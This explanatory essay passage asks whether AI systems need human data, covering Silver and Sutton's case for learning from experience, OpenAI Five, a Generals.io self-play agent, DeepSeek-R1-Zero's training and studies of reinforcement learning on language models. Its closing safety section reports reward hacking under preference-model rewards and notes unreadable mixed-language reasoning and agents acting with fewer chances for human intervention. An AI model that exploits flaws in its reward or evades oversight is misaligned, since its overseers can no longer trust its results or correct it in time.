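David Silver led AlphaStar with Vinyals but now argues for relying much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that AI systems would soon learn mostly from their own experience.

### Imitation as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people produces competent systems. They doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman ones in many important subjects, because human data can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

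Human judges can also limit what a system learns. Suppose an expert scores cake recipes without baking them. A system trained on those scores can't earn a reward for a recipe that looks wrong to the expert but tastes wonderful. Silver and Sutton would have people eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call this kind of reward "grounded", because it measures the action's result. The tasters still supply human data, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are "not exact opposites".

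The argument about imitation applies to a system that only imitates. Vinyals treats imitation as a starting point for reinforcement learning, and AlphaStar gained more than 2,000 rating points after its imitation stage. Silver and Sutton's own example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, also started with human data. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

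Starting from human data can still limit what a system learns later, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen moves that the system tries. Suppose people almost never make an excellent move in Go, so a system trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in a billion. If the system meets the position a million times, it will probably never try the move. A player choosing at random among about 250 legal moves would try it about 4,000 times.

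Sutton took a stronger position in 2026. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), he told a Shanghai conference that researchers should let agents make their own discoveries instead of building human discoveries into them. He also thought that true superintelligence must free itself completely from human preconceptions. His new company, Oak Lab, wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Sutton admitted in Shanghai that he couldn't yet build his proposed design, and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

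Silver has founded a company too, Ineffable Intelligence. It aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Those methods can include human data, since AlphaStar started from human games.

### Dota 2 without replays

The video game Dota 2 is a harder test than Go of whether a system needs human examples. Two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's main building, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game by self-play, without imitating human players. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned many of them early.

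The system still relied on human knowledge, because the team used what it knew about the game to write a table of rewards before training began. A win added 5 points, a hero's death subtracted 1, and each unit of gold added 0.006. Collecting 1,000 gold early in a game was therefore worth 6 points before adjustments, more than winning. Such rewards ease the exploration problem because even a clumsy player collects some gold.

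The team also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and wrote rules for some decisions, including which items to buy. As Berner and colleagues pointed out, AlphaStar learned comparable decisions, such as what to build, with the help of statistics from human replays. OpenAI Five did use a little data from human games to vary the items its heroes carried in training.

The reward table helped a lot, but the agent could learn without it. When the team rewarded only winning and losing in a small test, the agent learned much more slowly but still reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, a random player scores 0, a handwritten program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. It is unknown whether this agent could have reached the champions' level with more training.

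Dota 2 may also be easier to explore than StarCraft. Each side has a constant stream of soldiers that march and attack without orders, so a game can progress even if both teams play badly. In StarCraft, players have to build their own armies.

### A strategy game from scratch

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained without human games or a table of rewards. It plays Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game in which players spread armies across a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. The agent started with random weights and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

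Training failed on the full-sized game because random players rarely captured a base. The team solved this by starting with the two bases only 2 to 6 squares apart. Each time the agent won at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent, they moved the bases further apart, until the distance was 17 to 28 squares. In the same way, a beginner could learn the counter game with three counters before trying seven.

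After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers had imitated expert replays and used extra rewards, but reached only the top 25 on the public ladder. The new agent also had a far faster simulator, so the improvement doesn't prove that human examples had limited the earlier agent.

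The Generals.io agent is good evidence that strategy games with hidden information don't always require human examples. Its designers still used their understanding of the game to choose an easier starting position, but this gave the agent much less information than an archive of replays would. StarCraft II is a far larger game, though. The Generals.io agent chooses among fewer than 5,000 actions at a time, compared with 10²⁶ for AlphaStar, and starting with the two bases side by side wouldn't teach a StarCraft agent how to build an army.

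### Reasoning without worked examples

For language models, "no human data" can mean training without human demonstrations of a particular task, or training without any human-written text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, meets only the first description.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company gave a pretrained model mathematics, programming and logic problems. The company told the model to reason before answering but gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format.

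For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers with rewards r₁ to r₁₆. Training compared each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four answers earn 1 and twelve earn 0, each correct answer has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

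On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The starting accuracy matters as much as the final one. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that wrote random symbols would almost never solve it.

Pretraining provided that starting ability. The base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledged that this data exposed the model to many examples of reasoning and enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can become much better at reasoning without a special set of demonstrations, but not that it can learn to reason without human text.

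R1-Zero also used human data differently from AlphaStar. DeepSeek applied a very weak KL penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty slowed sudden changes but didn't keep the model close to human text throughout training.

DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, in an order closer to Vinyals's. It first trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, then used reinforcement learning, and then did another round of each.

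| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| User preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

Adding demonstrations made little difference to the final mathematics score, but the finished model was much better at following instructions and writing answers that users would like.

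### What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME could mean it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

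Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a large pretrained model was ahead of its reinforcement-learning version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

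Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but don't add new kinds of reasoning. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the models' reasoning on 25 very hard problems from one test, and the base model had reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them.

This finding suggests that reinforcement learning in language models depends heavily on what the models learned from people. But it also supports Silver and Sutton's concern, because a system that only gets better at selecting among abilities it learned from people won't go far beyond them. Yue and colleagues thought that longer training, better exploration and more interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

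Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that Yuan and colleagues (2025) found reinforcement learning can combine existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) found sudden improvements on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the tasks follow a curriculum.

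Shen and colleagues studied the question in chess, where they could control what the models had learned. They trained small language models on human games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model was rewarded only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already rated as likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. It therefore did more than strengthen moves that were already likely, but this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because a model that gives a move a 4% probability has about an even chance of producing it at least once in 16 attempts.

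The chess experiments also measured how human data affects later practice. Shen and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, and C is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, measured relative to a fixed amount, C_ref. L is the model's error in predicting human moves after pretraining, N is the model's size, and T is the amount of human data it was trained on. A lower L gives a higher R, and a larger T makes R rise faster as C increases. For example, ten times more reinforcement learning might add 5 percentage points for a model pretrained on few human games and 10 points for one pretrained on many.

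Developers with a fixed budget have to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that it was best to put nearly all of a small budget into pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for one of the smaller models. A larger model trained on mathematical text showed a similar relationship between pretraining and later improvement, but the team didn't work out the best division for it.

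These results support the claim that human data makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but they can't show that it is necessary. Every model in the experiment started from human games, and AlphaZero had already mastered chess without any. AlphaZero had the help of search and self-play, though, while Shen and colleagues' models were rewarded only for solving whole puzzles. For reasoning in language models, the team considered learning from experience alone "not yet practical" because of the exploration problem.

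*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that a model never acquired in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also warns that new skills are hard to add later, and recommends including examples of reasoning from early in pretraining, but it says these examples can be real or synthetic. So a model may need a capable starting point, but not one built entirely from human data. Sutton opposes synthetic data as well, and Sequoia Capital quotes him and his co-founder as calling it "a big mistake".

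### Human faults and unfamiliar strategies

Human data also affects safety, because people can more easily predict and check a system that acts and reasons as they do. Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret. They also warn that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to read. The base model had learned both languages, and the reward for a correct answer did not favor using only one. When DeepSeek added a reward for using a single language, performance fell slightly. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable.

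Rewards can also produce strategies that people don't expect. OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map more often than human players do and took more risks with badly injured ones. These strategies helped it win, whereas the early StarCraft agent's equally unfamiliar strategy of lifting its buildings out of reach only helped it avoid losing. Such surprises are harmless in a game, but an agent that controls money or machinery could cause damage before anyone understood what it was doing.

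Imitation has risks too, because it copies people's faults. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. To correct such errors, it would have to test its beliefs against the world. A model trained on modern text also learns from people's lies and prejudices, and human approval is an imperfect safeguard. DeepSeek found that too much training with rewards from a model of users' preferences led to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. It therefore used those rewards only in the last 400 training steps.

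Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits in learning from experience. An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious harm. Both depend on someone noticing the problem in time, and Silver and Sutton admit that success isn't guaranteed. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow down AI that improves itself. The delay would be smaller in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check results quickly.

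Vinyals warned that AlphaStar might not keep to a human pace during self-play. This applies to safety too, since starting from human behaviour may not be enough to keep a system human-like, though Vinyals doesn't appear to have made a safety argument for imitation himself.
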